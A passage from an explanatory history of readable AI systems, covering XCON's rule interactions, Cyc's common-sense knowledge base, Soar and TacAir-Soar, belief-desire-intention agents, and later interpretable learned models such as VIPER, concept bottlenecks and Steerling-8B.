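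Suppose an old rule attaches any disk drive to an empty controller, and a programmer adds the rule about dual-port drives. An order arrives with two controllers, one dual-port drive and one ordinary drive. The new rule runs first because it is more specific, and it uses both controllers. That leaves no empty controller for the ordinary drive, unless a third rule adds one to the order. A reviewer who read either rule alone would approve it.

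A set of 250 rules contains about 31,000 pairs that might interact in this way, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. R1 grouped its rules by subtask, so most pairs never competed directly, but a choice in one subtask could still affect what the rules found in the next. McDermott calculated that an average of three rules might fire after any given rule. With three possibilities at each step, a run of 1,000 steps would have about 10^477 possible sequences. Most of those could never occur with a real customer order, but tests could cover only a tiny fraction of the rest.

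Testing was also slow. The experts in the 1979 trial spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the other 48, for a total of about 58 hours, or just over seven working days. At the 1987 rate, about 90 rules would have changed before they finished.

Reading the record after a failure was much easier. A trace of the run listed the thousand or so rule firings in order, and someone could follow them to the one that had misplaced a cable. Chapman had found the same asymmetry in partly ordered plans.

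McDermott saw early on that adding rules piecemeal would make R1 harder for its maintainers to understand. His team's 1980 rewrite took four person-months and removed a third of the rules, and he expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite. Yen, Juang and MacGregor trace the general problem to rules whose function nobody has properly specified, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*. A rule might propose a step, reject an alternative or carry out a choice, and the reader has to guess which.

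DEC began rewriting XCON in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". In RIME, programmers stated what part each rule played in solving a problem, so that the program's control flow no longer depended on which rule happened to have more conditions. (Soar, in which researchers rebuilt part of R1, draws similar distinctions.) The maintainers already had 6,200 readable rules, but they also needed a readable account of how the rules worked together.

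### Brittleness

Expert systems were often brittle, failing abruptly on cases slightly outside those their designers had written for. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) give one reason, which is that the rules often don't specify the limits of the knowledge in them. A rule fires whenever its conditions match, even on a case that a human specialist would usually recognize as outside the specialty.

In 1984, John McCarthy described telling MYCIN about a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of dehydration long before the two weeks were up. Doctors know to replace the fluids, but nobody had written a rule for it. Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, gave the example of a skin-disease program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because the car had reddish spots.

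R1's failures were less dramatic, but McDermott recorded how much work it took to fix them. The program laid out every computer in a straight line, as if the room were indefinitely long, so it couldn't work out the exact length of some cables. Extending it to lay out equipment in real rooms took about three months and 100 rules. R1 was also designed to add the missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of all orders. The factories couldn't use the resulting layouts because they assembled whatever they could from the original order while someone contacted the customer. Fixing this took less than a person-month and about 50 rules.

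Opaque systems are also brittle on unfamiliar cases. A readable system is easier to repair, since its builders can usually find the missing or faulty rule. But when people write all the knowledge by hand, they also have to find and write each exception. Three months' work on floor plans, for example, improved only R1's handling of floor plans.

### Cyc's attempt to write down common sense

Lenat left a professorship at Stanford and started Cyc in 1984 to write down the ordinary knowledge that every expert system lacked. A program with basic facts about cars and diseases would not diagnose a car with measles, and expert systems in different fields could share the same background knowledge. Lenat also expected that a program with enough common sense could learn the rest by reading.

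*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the facts the project's staff typed in. People have to be awake to eat. You can usually see someone's nose but not their heart. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because their readers already know them, but a program needs them to understand even simple sentences. It has to decide, for example, whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure in "the box is in the pen".

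Lenat thought machine learning and automatic reading could not replace the initial work of entering knowledge by hand, because both require a system that already knows a good deal. He planned for his staff to write about a million assertions, after which Cyc would begin to collect knowledge for itself in the mid-1990s. By 1995 the staff had put in 100 person-years of work and entered the million assertions, using about 100,000 basic concepts.

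Cyc's developers wrote the assertions in a form of logic and placed each one in one or more contexts. "You can see people's noses" holds in a context that assumes adequate light, and "you can't see anything" holds in a context of total darkness, so the two don't conflict. Most assertions were true by default, and the program decided whether a conclusion held by comparing the arguments for and against it.

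Early expert systems had used numerical weights for this, like the 0.7 in MYCIN's rule. Lenat warned that builders ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would narrowly override another. Anyone can read a weight of 0.99982, but it doesn't show which rule the builder was trying to override. Cyc's staff instead stated explicitly that one assertion was less likely than another.

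Cyc's reasoning also took a lot of computation. Its language could express beliefs about beliefs and statements about other assertions, and no program can draw every valid conclusion from statements in such a rich language in a reasonable time. Lenat therefore accepted that Cyc would miss some conclusions that followed from its assertions. His staff eventually wrote more than 1,000 specialised reasoning modules for common types of problem. The most general module was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and they switched it off in 2010.

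Common sense turned out to be brittle too. As in XCON, the errors came from combinations that no one had considered when writing the separate entries. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it, because the staff had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts but not that a statue has to keep its shape. It also concluded that everyone in the world was a friend of Lenat's, because everyone it had information about was. A commenter on Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recalls a television documentary in which Cyc asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. It had assertions that people have no electrical parts and that an electric shaver is in some sense part of the person holding it.

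Cyc's size also made it harder to add knowledge. By 2010 a version of Cyc for researchers had more than 20,000 contexts, some 50 levels deep in the hierarchy. Choosing the right context for a new assertion could take a trained specialist several minutes.

### Whether Cyc failed

Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*, puts the project's totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is roughly 15,000 assertions per person-year, or 60 per working day, at nearly $7 each. Lenat's 1985 plan allowed about 150 person-years to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles, which was supposed to be enough for the program to start being useful. The project used about 13 times as much labour, and Cyc still didn't learn by reading.

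Liu concludes that Cyc failed. It never reached the general intelligence that Lenat had predicted, and its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also sold. Liu also finds that the cost of an assertion fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after 2015, which might mean that Cyc's existing knowledge had begun to make new knowledge easier to add. But the later entries may have been easier in themselves, since formalising business rules that a client has already written down takes less effort than working out what everybody knows about everyday things such as fruit.

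Lenat, by contrast, spoke of the "doneness of Cyc" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), and said that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge. The article describes a system for finding possible insider trading, which flagged one case after inferring that two people must know each other because an organisation chart showed they had once sat next to each other. Another system helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for studies and could show the chain of reasoning behind each choice. The clinic's project offers some support for Lenat's idea of shared background knowledge. He said in 2019 that it had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions used to answer its queries were already in Cyc.

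Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote Lenat's last paper, called Cyc "neither a success nor a failure" in a 2023 tribute. He noted that the company was still in business after almost 40 years, which very few AI companies have managed. He also quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who credited Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could cover significant portions of common sense. Marcus thought the aim was right but that the field would need another way to reach it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, observe that the goal of a comprehensive, general-purpose store of knowledge persists.

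The two sides are partly judging different things. Staying in business shows that customers would pay for Cyc, but not that they were paying for its common sense. Liu's case is stronger when measured against Lenat's own goals, because Lenat repeatedly predicted self-directed learning and it didn't happen. Neither side can say how much capability Cyc gave up compared with an opaque system, because the company published almost no tests of it. Marcus himself thought secrecy was Cyc's biggest problem from an academic point of view, and outsiders couldn't read most of its assertions even though they were written in a readable form.

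Cyc stored knowledge in a readable form and relied on people to enter it. The staff tried games and automatic translation from English to speed up the work, but in 2023 they were still checking each new assertion by hand for accuracy, generality and the right context. By then, language models had learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone entering it. In his last paper, Lenat hoped that language models could take over the translation into Cyc's logic, leaving people to check the results.

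## Soar and belief-desire-intention agents in the field, 1983 to 2005

Cyc relied on people to enter its knowledge and seldom had to act in a world that changed as it reasoned. Two research projects in the 1980s addressed these problems while keeping the agent's goals readable. Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar, which turns the results of its own problem solving into new rules. At SRI International, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which follows written procedures and can switch between them as events occur. Both designs led to practical systems, and the best documented is a Soar program that flew simulated military aircraft.

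### How Soar chooses its next step

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states and the operators that lead from one to another. *SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) illustrates this with the eight puzzle, a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. A state is an arrangement of the tiles, and an operator slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. Soar's long-term knowledge is a set of production rules. Its working memory holds the current goals, states and operators.

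Soar makes each decision in two phases. In the first, every rule that matches working memory fires, until no rule has anything to add. Some rules add detail to the description of the situation. Others propose operators or add preferences, such as that one operator is better than another or should be rejected. In the second phase, a fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects an operator. If two rules conflict, both preferences appear in memory, where a reader can see the conflict, whereas in R1 a new rule could silently take over from an old one.

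Sometimes the preferences don't settle the choice. Suppose three tiles could move into the gap and no rule favours any of them. Soar then reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal of choosing among the three moves. Within the subgoal, it can try each move on an imagined board and evaluate the result. Soar also creates a subgoal if it has selected an operator it doesn't know how to carry out, or if it can't immediately evaluate a position. A subgoal can reach its own impasse, which produces a stack of goals like the one in STRIPS, but in Soar the choice between alternatives can itself be a goal, with its own visible reasoning.

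When a subgoal produces a result, a process called chunking stores it as a new rule. Chunking traces the result back to the facts it depended on from before the impasse. Those facts become the rule's conditions, with variables replacing particular objects where possible, and the result becomes its action. If Soar worked out that sliding a certain tile left was the best move, the new rule makes Soar prefer that move whenever the relevant tiles are in the same arrangement, so the impasse doesn't occur again.

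A chunk, which is a rule that Soar has learned, has the same format as a handwritten rule, so people can read it or delete it. But it leaves out the reasoning that led to it. When Soar later uses the chunk, the trace shows a rule stating a preference, and an auditor who wants the justification needs a record of how Soar learned the rule. MYCIN's rules similarly left out their justifications. Chunks could also be too general, and in 1987 Newell and colleagues listed recovery from such mistakes among the abilities Soar still lacked.

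### R1-Soar and learned expertise

To test Soar on expert work, its developers rebuilt parts of existing expert systems using the same knowledge. Their main effort was R1-Soar, which configured computers as R1 (DEC's XCON) did. R1 had about 3,300 rules by then, and R1-Soar covered roughly a quarter of R1's functions. Newell and colleagues stopped there because they thought they could clearly extend the program to the whole job if the effort were worthwhile.

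McDermott's team had to write rules telling R1 what to do at nearly every step. R1-Soar's developers could instead describe the basic operations of configuring a computer and what counted as a good result, then let the program search for a layout. The search was slow at first, but chunking stored its results as rules, so on later orders the program behaved more like an expert who recognises what to do. The developers could also write some of the expert rules themselves and let the program learn others.

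This was a direct attempt to get round the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and it partly worked. R1-Soar acquired readable expertise that nobody had typed in. But everything it learned followed from the operations and criteria its developers had given it, so chunking made the program faster but didn't enable it to configure a component that nobody had described. In 1987 Soar could not yet acquire new tasks by itself or learn from reading or instruction. Chunking saved developers the work of writing down shortcuts, but someone still had to describe the components and how they could fit together. The team rebuilt only a quarter of R1, so it is unclear how much work the rest would have taken.

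### When learned rules cost more than they save

A new rule saves Soar from repeating some problem solving, but Soar has to keep checking whether the rule's conditions match. For some rules, which Soar's developers called "expensive chunks", this checking took longer than the problem solving they replaced.

For example, a robot might move around a grid where each square is listed with its four neighbours. The robot finds a six-move route to a charger, and chunking produces a rule with six linked conditions: the robot's square has a neighbour, that square has a neighbour, and so on until one of them contains the charger. To test the rule, the matching program may have to follow 4 possible first steps, 16 two-step paths and so on up to 4,096 six-step paths, for a total of 5,460 partial matches. A rule learned from a ten-move route could produce more than a million partial matches at the last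 step alone. The original search may have needed only about 24 checks, because other rules steered it toward the charger at each step. Matching has no such guidance, and much of it has to be repeated each time the robot moves, even if the rule turns out not to apply.

In 1990, Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found that chunking reduced the number of steps Soar took but sometimes made its total running time much longer. Counting only steps would therefore have missed the slowdown. The slowdown also made response times unpredictable, a serious defect in an agent that has to meet deadlines. Steven Minton had already found a similar effect in another learning program, and researchers came to call it the utility problem.

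The three proposed restricting what the rules could express by allowing an object only one value for each attribute. A square would have one entry under "north neighbour", one under "east neighbour" and so on, instead of four under "neighbour". Each condition then has at most one possible match once the preceding ones are fixed, so testing the six-move rule takes about six checks.

Restricted rules are less general. The unrestricted rule covers any six-move route to the charger, while a restricted rule covers only one sequence of directions, such as north, north, east, north, east, east. There are 4,096 such sequences, and the robot might have to learn many of them separately. Programmers also have to represent a set of objects in a more roundabout form, such as a chain in which each object points to the next. Each restricted rule is no harder to read than an unrestricted one, but there may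 be far more of them.

Rules that each took little computing to match also caused trouble in large numbers. Robert Doorenbos (1993) studied Soar systems that learned very large rule sets, one of which reached 113,938 rules, and found that standard matching methods slowed down as the sets grew. An improved method let two of his systems learn more than 100,000 rules each without slowing down significantly, but auditing rule sets of that size would still take a long time. At one minute per rule, an auditor would need about 237 eight-hour days to read the largest set. The auditor could still use a trace to see which rules had fired in a given run, so investigating one decision would remain practical long after the system had grown too large to review in full.

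### Beliefs, goals and stacks of intentions

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) responds to events by choosing from a library of plans that people wrote in advance. A planner such as STRIPS instead assembles a new plan from individual operators, and the world may change before it finishes. PRS is the best-known early example of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as commitments, which spare people from reconsidering everything they do at every moment.

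The agent's beliefs are a database of what it takes to be true, such as "the lift is working". Its desires, usually called goals, are what it is trying to achieve. Its intentions are the plans it has committed to carrying out. In 1996, Anand Rao expressed these ideas compactly in the programming language AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a context and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new goal or a changed belief. The context is a condition that must hold for the plan to be usable. The body lists actions and further goals.

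Each intention is a stack of plans. If a plan's body contains a goal, the agent finds a plan for that goal and puts it on top. That plan has to finish before the one underneath can continue. An unrelated event starts a new stack. The table shows an imaginary delivery robot with two intentions.

| What happens | First intention, newest plan first | Second intention |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for a parcel on the third floor | Deliver parcel | None |
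| The robot needs to reach the third floor, and the lift is working | Take lift / deliver parcel | None |
| The battery runs low | Take lift / deliver parcel | Recharge |
| The robot recharges, and the lift breaks down meanwhile | Take lift / deliver parcel | Finished |
| The lift plan fails, and the robot switches to the ramp | Use ramp / deliver parcel | None |

At any point, a reader can see from the robot's intention stacks what it is doing, which larger goal that serves, and what it has put on hold. Each plan's context helps explain why the robot chose it. For example, the robot took the ramp because "the lift is working" had become false. PRS could also use written plans to choose between other plans, which kept that reasoning readable too. AgentSpeak doesn't specify which event an agent should handle first, which of several usable plans it should adopt, or which intention it should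 work on next. Developers supply functions that make these choices, and if they write them in ordinary program code, the stacks alone won't explain why the robot recharged before delivering the parcel.

Choosing plans from a library avoids most of the search that Bylander and Chapman showed to be hard, but the agent can't handle a situation for which nobody has written a plan. This limitation matters less in organisations that already work from written procedures. For instance, researchers applied PRS to faults in the space shuttle's thrusters, for which NASA had written step-by-step instructions for astronauts and ground staff. The developers could start from those instructions rather than from interviews with experts.

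### TacAir-Soar in simulated air combat

Military aviation is also full of written procedures. In the 1990s the US military's research agency, DARPA, wanted a simulated battlefield with around 50,000 aircraft, ships, vehicles and other participants, with no more than about 1,000 people operating them. Its existing simulated forces needed close supervision, and training one human controller took about six months. In 1992, Laird and colleagues at the University of Michigan and elsewhere began building TacAir-Soar to provide simulated pilots that could fly whole missions by themselves.

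Each copy of TacAir-Soar flew one simulated aircraft. It received instrument readings, radio messages and descriptions of other aircraft as numbers and symbols, and sent back commands such as a new heading or altitude. The system had more than 4,500 production rules, which implemented more than 400 operators (Jones and Laird, 1997, *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*). The developers wrote these rules from military documents and interviews. They still saw a version that acquired its expertise automatically as future work.

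Jones and Laird give an example of how the rules worked together. A pilot has the goal of destroying a target, with subgoals of using weapons against it and firing a Sidewinder, a short-range missile. The radar then shows the target turning. One rule calculates a new attack heading, another determines that the target is out of the Sidewinder's range, and a third proposes using a longer-range Sparrow instead. If the target had turned only slightly, the higher goals and the choice of missile would not have changed. The goal hierarchy limits how much the pilot must reconsider, and a developer can read it to see why the pilot changed missiles.

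The hierarchy took little extra effort, because the military already described its doctrine and tactics as goals and subgoals. It also gave TacAir-Soar's rules some of the structure that DEC later had to add to XCON. There were about 11 rules per operator, so a maintainer could start from an operator and look at its small group of rules, although rules in different groups could still affect each other through memory.

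Computing time was a greater concern. In 1995 one workstation could run at most six pilots, so the 200 or more aircraft the team planned to fly at once would have needed at least 34 workstations. Much of the time went on geometry, because rules calculated quantities such as the collision course for every aircraft in view, and each intermediate result set off another round of matching. Jones and Laird moved these calculations into a C program, which passed the finished values to the rules. They also had each pilot classify other aircraft as needing low, medium or high attention, and calculated the full details only where they mattered. When an aircraft disappeared from radar, the C program kept estimating its position, so the rules no longer had to.

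These changes made the rules faster without hiding the tactical decisions. A developer could still see that a pilot had turned to a heading to intercept a target, and could check the arithmetic separately. The attention levels also made the record more useful, since they could show why a pilot had overlooked a distant aircraft. The team had expected efficiency to make the program less like a human pilot, but to their surprise, each change seemed to make it more like one.

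The main test was Synthetic Theater of War 1997 (STOW '97), a military training exercise. Jones, Laird and Nielsen (1998), in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, report that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise, which ran for 48 continuous hours. The program flew 722 sorties, more than 95% of them successfully. This was a much larger test than the first trials of MYCIN and R1, and unlike those programs, TacAir-Soar had to respond continuously to other participants.

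TacAir-Soar later flew bombing and air-defence suppression missions alongside human pilots in simulators. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes a five-day exercise in July 1998 in which it flew more than 200 sorties (another account by the developers gives 174 missions). On the first two days it shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. But the trainees were supposed to be protecting its aircraft, which were too busy fighting to carry out their own missions. By the end of the week the trainees had improved, and the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets. At one point a human pilot who had lost his flight leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it until a controller intervened.

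### Tracing a pilot's decision back to its source

The military required that someone be able to check the behaviour of its simulated forces. According to Nielsen and colleagues, TacAir-Soar's developers met this requirement in three ways. They linked rules to the doctrine, documents and expert interviews behind them, let people inspect a simulated pilot's decisions while it was flying, and had military experts judge its behaviour.

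The links supplied the justifications that Clancey had found missing from MYCIN's rules. A reader who wanted to know why a pilot had broken off an attack could find the rule that fired and follow its link to the passage of doctrine that justified it. The reader could also use the link to dispute a rule that misstated the doctrine or applied it where its writers had never meant it to apply. Maintaining such links takes work, since a developer who changes a rule also has to check that the source still supports it.

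The experts could see TacAir-Soar's inputs and decisions, but they wanted to better understand the simulated pilot's picture of the situation when it made a choice. The developers built them the Situational Awareness Panel, which showed that picture graphically alongside the decision. The information was presumably already in working memory, but a human pilot judging whether a turn was sensible thinks about where the other aircraft are, and a list of symbols and numbers shows that poorly. A legible agent may therefore need a good display as well as a faithful record, and someone has to design that display for the people who will check the agent.

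A readable record also covers only the program that keeps it. In a demonstration later in 1998, 40 TacAir-Soar aircraft took orders from an experimental command program called COREBA. It combined written rules with other methods, including genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions through repeated variation and selection. TacAir-Soar's record could show that an aircraft had gone somewhere because it was ordered to, but finding out why COREBA gave the order would have required a record from COREBA.

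### Nonstandard radio calls and other failures

The rules were most clearly limited in handling radio conversations. TacAir-Soar understood and produced messages by matching them to a large set of templates. This method suited the short standard phrases that the military trains its pilots to use, but Jones and Laird observed that no human sticks to those phrases in real combat. The templates worked well between simulated pilots but failed when a person was talking.

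In the 1998 demonstrations, software converted human speech into text for TacAir-Soar. One human pilot, leading a TacAir-Soar wingman, used imprecise phrases, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When the leader then told it to turn to heading 270, it replied "Roger", asked him to authenticate himself, and kept its course. It was following a sensible rule that required pilots to verify unknown orders with a code, but the rule's designers probably hadn't pictured this situation. Once the leader gave the correct response, the wingman obeyed and rejoined him. Nielsen and colleagues tell this as a funny story, and it did no harm in a simulator, but in a real fight the delay could have led to the loss of both aircraft.

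The failure was easy to explain afterward, and people could work around it. New pilots needed only about five minutes of training in the vocabulary to lead TacAir-Soar aircraft into combat. But the pilots were adapting to the program's limits, which is harder to arrange when the speakers are members of the public.

People flying close to TacAir-Soar aircraft in detailed simulators noticed jerky corrections that earlier observers had missed. In 1998 TacAir-Soar's pilots could manoeuvre to avoid missiles but could not yet use flares or jamming. The developers, like McDermott, also had difficulty drawing out what experts know. They spent several days designing a way to calculate when a pilot should release its bombs before military experts, who had not thought to mention it earlier, told them that combat aircraft already have an instrument for this.

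### Why the price stayed low

TacAir-Soar is good evidence that a legible agent can work at a useful scale. Thousands of readable rules controlled aircraft in real time for two days, and the developers reduced the computation it needed while keeping its decisions readable. But the simulation removed much of what makes flying hard to describe in rules. The simulator supplied each aircraft's type, range and heading, so TacAir-Soar did not have to recognise aircraft in camera images. It could set a heading and leave other software to move the control surfaces. The missions followed written doctrine, and most of the other speakers used a small vocabulary. In a domain without these advantages, developers would have to write many more rules or hand large parts of the job to components that people can't read.

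The project's goal also favoured a legible design. The military wanted simulated pilots that behaved like trained humans, so Jones and Laird had to watch for cases in which the program was "too good". An opaque system that flew better than any person would have had little advantage by that standard. The 95% success rate therefore doesn't measure how much fighting ability TacAir-Soar gave up to be legible, and no trained neural network in 1997 could fly the same range of missions for comparison.

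A later result suggests that the loss could be large where winning is all that matters. In August 2020 a neural network that Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight contest run by DARPA. The network fought a single opponent at close range with guns and had precise information about the other aircraft's position. It did not have to plan a bombing run, follow rules of engagement or take new orders over the radio, so the result doesn't show which design would do better on one of TacAir-Soar's missions. Experts also find split-second manoeuvring hard to put into words, whereas they had already written down much of what a pilot needs to know about missions, formations and orders.

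## Learned systems built to be read, 2018 to 2026

XCON, Cyc and TacAir-Soar were readable, but people had written nearly everything in them by hand. The neural networks that later overtook such systems differ in both respects, so their success doesn't show which property limited the older systems. Readable formats may reduce a system's capability, or they may be harmless, and the older systems may instead have been limited by the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of getting expert knowledge into a system by hand. Soar did learn readable rules, but they only restated what followed from knowledge its developers had already supplied.

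A fairer test needs systems that learn from data or experience and store what they learn in a form people can read. Researchers have built several since 2018, and the penalty for making them readable ranges from none to a thousandfold increase in computing.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation of the older systems' defeat in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually win by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes these programs as computing gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for instance,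 programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation.

In the essay, Sutton objects to building human knowledge into systems, whatever form it takes. He never discusses whether people can read the winning systems. One of the two methods he recommends is search, which STRIPS also used. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through explicit sequences of moves. These could have been printed out, but the computer examined some 200 million positions a second, far too many for people to read more than a small fraction.

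Two of Sutton's remarks bear indirectly on legibility. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and if he is right, a complete account of a capable system might be too long for anyone to read. He also warns against building in "how we think we think". A designer who forces a network to work through named concepts or if-then questions is arguably doing that, even if the network learns everything else. But Sutton gives no evidence that such a constraint must make a system less capable, and he says that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, though they tend to in practice.

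His argument does suggest what to measure, which is whether a readable design keeps improving as computing grows or levels off.

### Trees, programs and named concepts

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, fits a tree to copy a neural network that has already learned the task. The tree then attempts the task, and VIPER looks up what the network would have done in every situation the tree reached, including those the network would never have reached. It adds these examples to the training data, gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would badly hurt performance, and fits a new tree.

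VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score of 21 on the video game Pong. Reading all 769 of its nodes would take a while, but if the tree were evenly balanced, someone could trace any single move through about ten questions. The tree format also made proofs practical, and Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree never loses at a simplified version of Pong.

VIPER's tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. TacAir-Soar's simulator provided the same kind of input. Someone has to supply these quantities before the tree can branch on them.

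Abhinav Verma and colleagues (2018) used a trained network to guide a search for short programs that drive a simulated racing car. The programs were slower than the network, by 13% on one track and 45% on a harder one, but they steered more smoothly and performed better on tracks not used in training. The researchers gave the search a template based on a standard type of engineering controller, so the programs had some human knowledge built in as well as a readable format.

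In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which can start from raw images. In their bird classifier, one part of the network converts a photograph into scores for 112 named attributes, such as wing colour, and another part uses only those scores to choose among 200 species. A birdwatcher who sees a wrong attribute can correct it, which may change the prediction. Koh and colleagues also used this method to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs.

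| Readable system | Task | Readable result | Opaque result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER's decision tree | Pong, with positions and speeds supplied | 21 points (the maximum) | 21 points |
| Verma and colleagues' program | Lap of an easier track | 62 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Verma and colleagues' program | Lap of a harder track | 159 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Concept bottleneck | Grading knee x-rays | Typical error of 0.42 grades | 0.44 grades |
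| Concept bottleneck | Naming 200 bird species | 19.9% wrong | 17.5% wrong |

The bird result comes from training both parts of the network together. When Koh and colleagues trained them separately, the error rose to about 24%. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that joint training can encode extra information in the concept scores, which may explain part of the gap. A score of 0.83 for "red wings" might also carry information about the beak, which would improve the prediction but mislead the reader.

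These results suggest that much of the older systems' trouble came from people writing everything by hand. A system that learns within a readable format can perform nearly as well as an opaque one, at least on a small task with a suitable vocabulary. People still had to choose that vocabulary and, for the bird task, label the attributes. Language models can now write the programs and apply the labels, which removes much of this work, but it is still unclear whether the formats can handle larger tasks.

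### Rudin's case that there is often no tax

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argued in 2019 that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterward. She said that on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning such as age or income, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones, contrary to the common assumption that readable models are less accurate.

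One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A learning program called CORELS produced a list of three rules with similar accuracy. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

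Rudin's explanation is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If the set of such models is large, it probably includes at least one simple model, which a learning program can search for. A readable model can also improve accuracy over time, because analysts can spot and fix data errors or absurd rules before training the next version.

The COMPAS example is also a limited test of readable models. Both COMPAS and the three rules are right only about two-thirds of the time, since much of what determines a future arrest isn't in the table. A more capable model could do little better with such data, so readability sacrifices little accuracy. Opaque models have also improved. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, predicted better than carefully tuned groups of decision trees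 on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Rudin's comparison may come out differently against such a model.

The argument applies much less directly to images, sound and ordinary text. A pixel has no useful meaning by itself, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A system must first turn such data into meaningful columns, which neural networks do well. Rudin believes readable networks are possible here too, and has helped build some that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. But the case for expecting no loss of accuracy is strongest when the columns already exist. An agent that approves loans from a standard form might be fully readable without losing accuracy, but expecting the same of an agent that also reads the applicant's letters would need a different justification.

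### Named concepts inside a language model

The company Guide Labs has tried to extend the concept bottleneck to general text. Its model Steerling-8B, which it describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), has about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Just before the model chooses its next words, a "concept module" splits its internal state into three parts:

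internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named concepts come from a fixed library. The model learns three times as many unnamed ones during training, and the residual is whatever remains. The model's last step only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so each word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. If the model gives the word "dose" a high score, a reader can calculate how much of that score came from a concept such as medication.

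Koh's approach needed people to label the training images. Guide Labs instead had a smaller model label about 11 billion passages of text, replacing human labour with computation. It also had human raters score a sample of the machine-written concept names for how well they fitted the evidence. These names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

To measure how much the module reduces capability, Guide Labs trained small models with and without it across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. The models with the module kept improving as compute increased, if anything faster than those without it. Guide Labs attributes the faster improvement to a handicap in the smallest models, since the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters but only about 4% in Steerling. The results are encouraging on the question that Sutton's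 argument raises, but the paired models were much smaller than Steerling, and Steerling's loss (a measure of prediction error) was slightly worse than expected from the small models.

But Steerling avoids a large loss of capability partly by leaving some of its reasoning unreadable. Guide Labs tried removing the residual so that every prediction would have to go through the concepts, but kept it because the model lost too much capability. In the finished model, concepts, including unnamed ones, account for about 88% of the total contribution to word scores. The module also sits at the end of the network, so a reader can see which concepts favoured a word but not why the network activated them.

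An outside test raises a more basic problem, which is that adjusting a model's named concepts may not reliably correct its errors. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised medical emergencies. It caught 47 of the 132 emergencies a doctor had written and missed the other 85. They then adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Of the five strengths they tried, switching the hazard concepts off altogether worked best, although the concepts' names suggest this would make Steerling miss more emergencies. It corrected 17 misses but made 25 correct answers wrong. Switching off randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong.

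On this task, editing Steerling's concepts did not reliably change its behaviour to match. An ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did better when Basu and colleagues pushed its internal state in a direction they had calculated after training. This corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled 4 of 65 correct answers. Steerling's weakness may be fixable, because Guide Labs found that a late version from its main training run also did not respond reliably to steering, and traced this to the model not having been steered during training.

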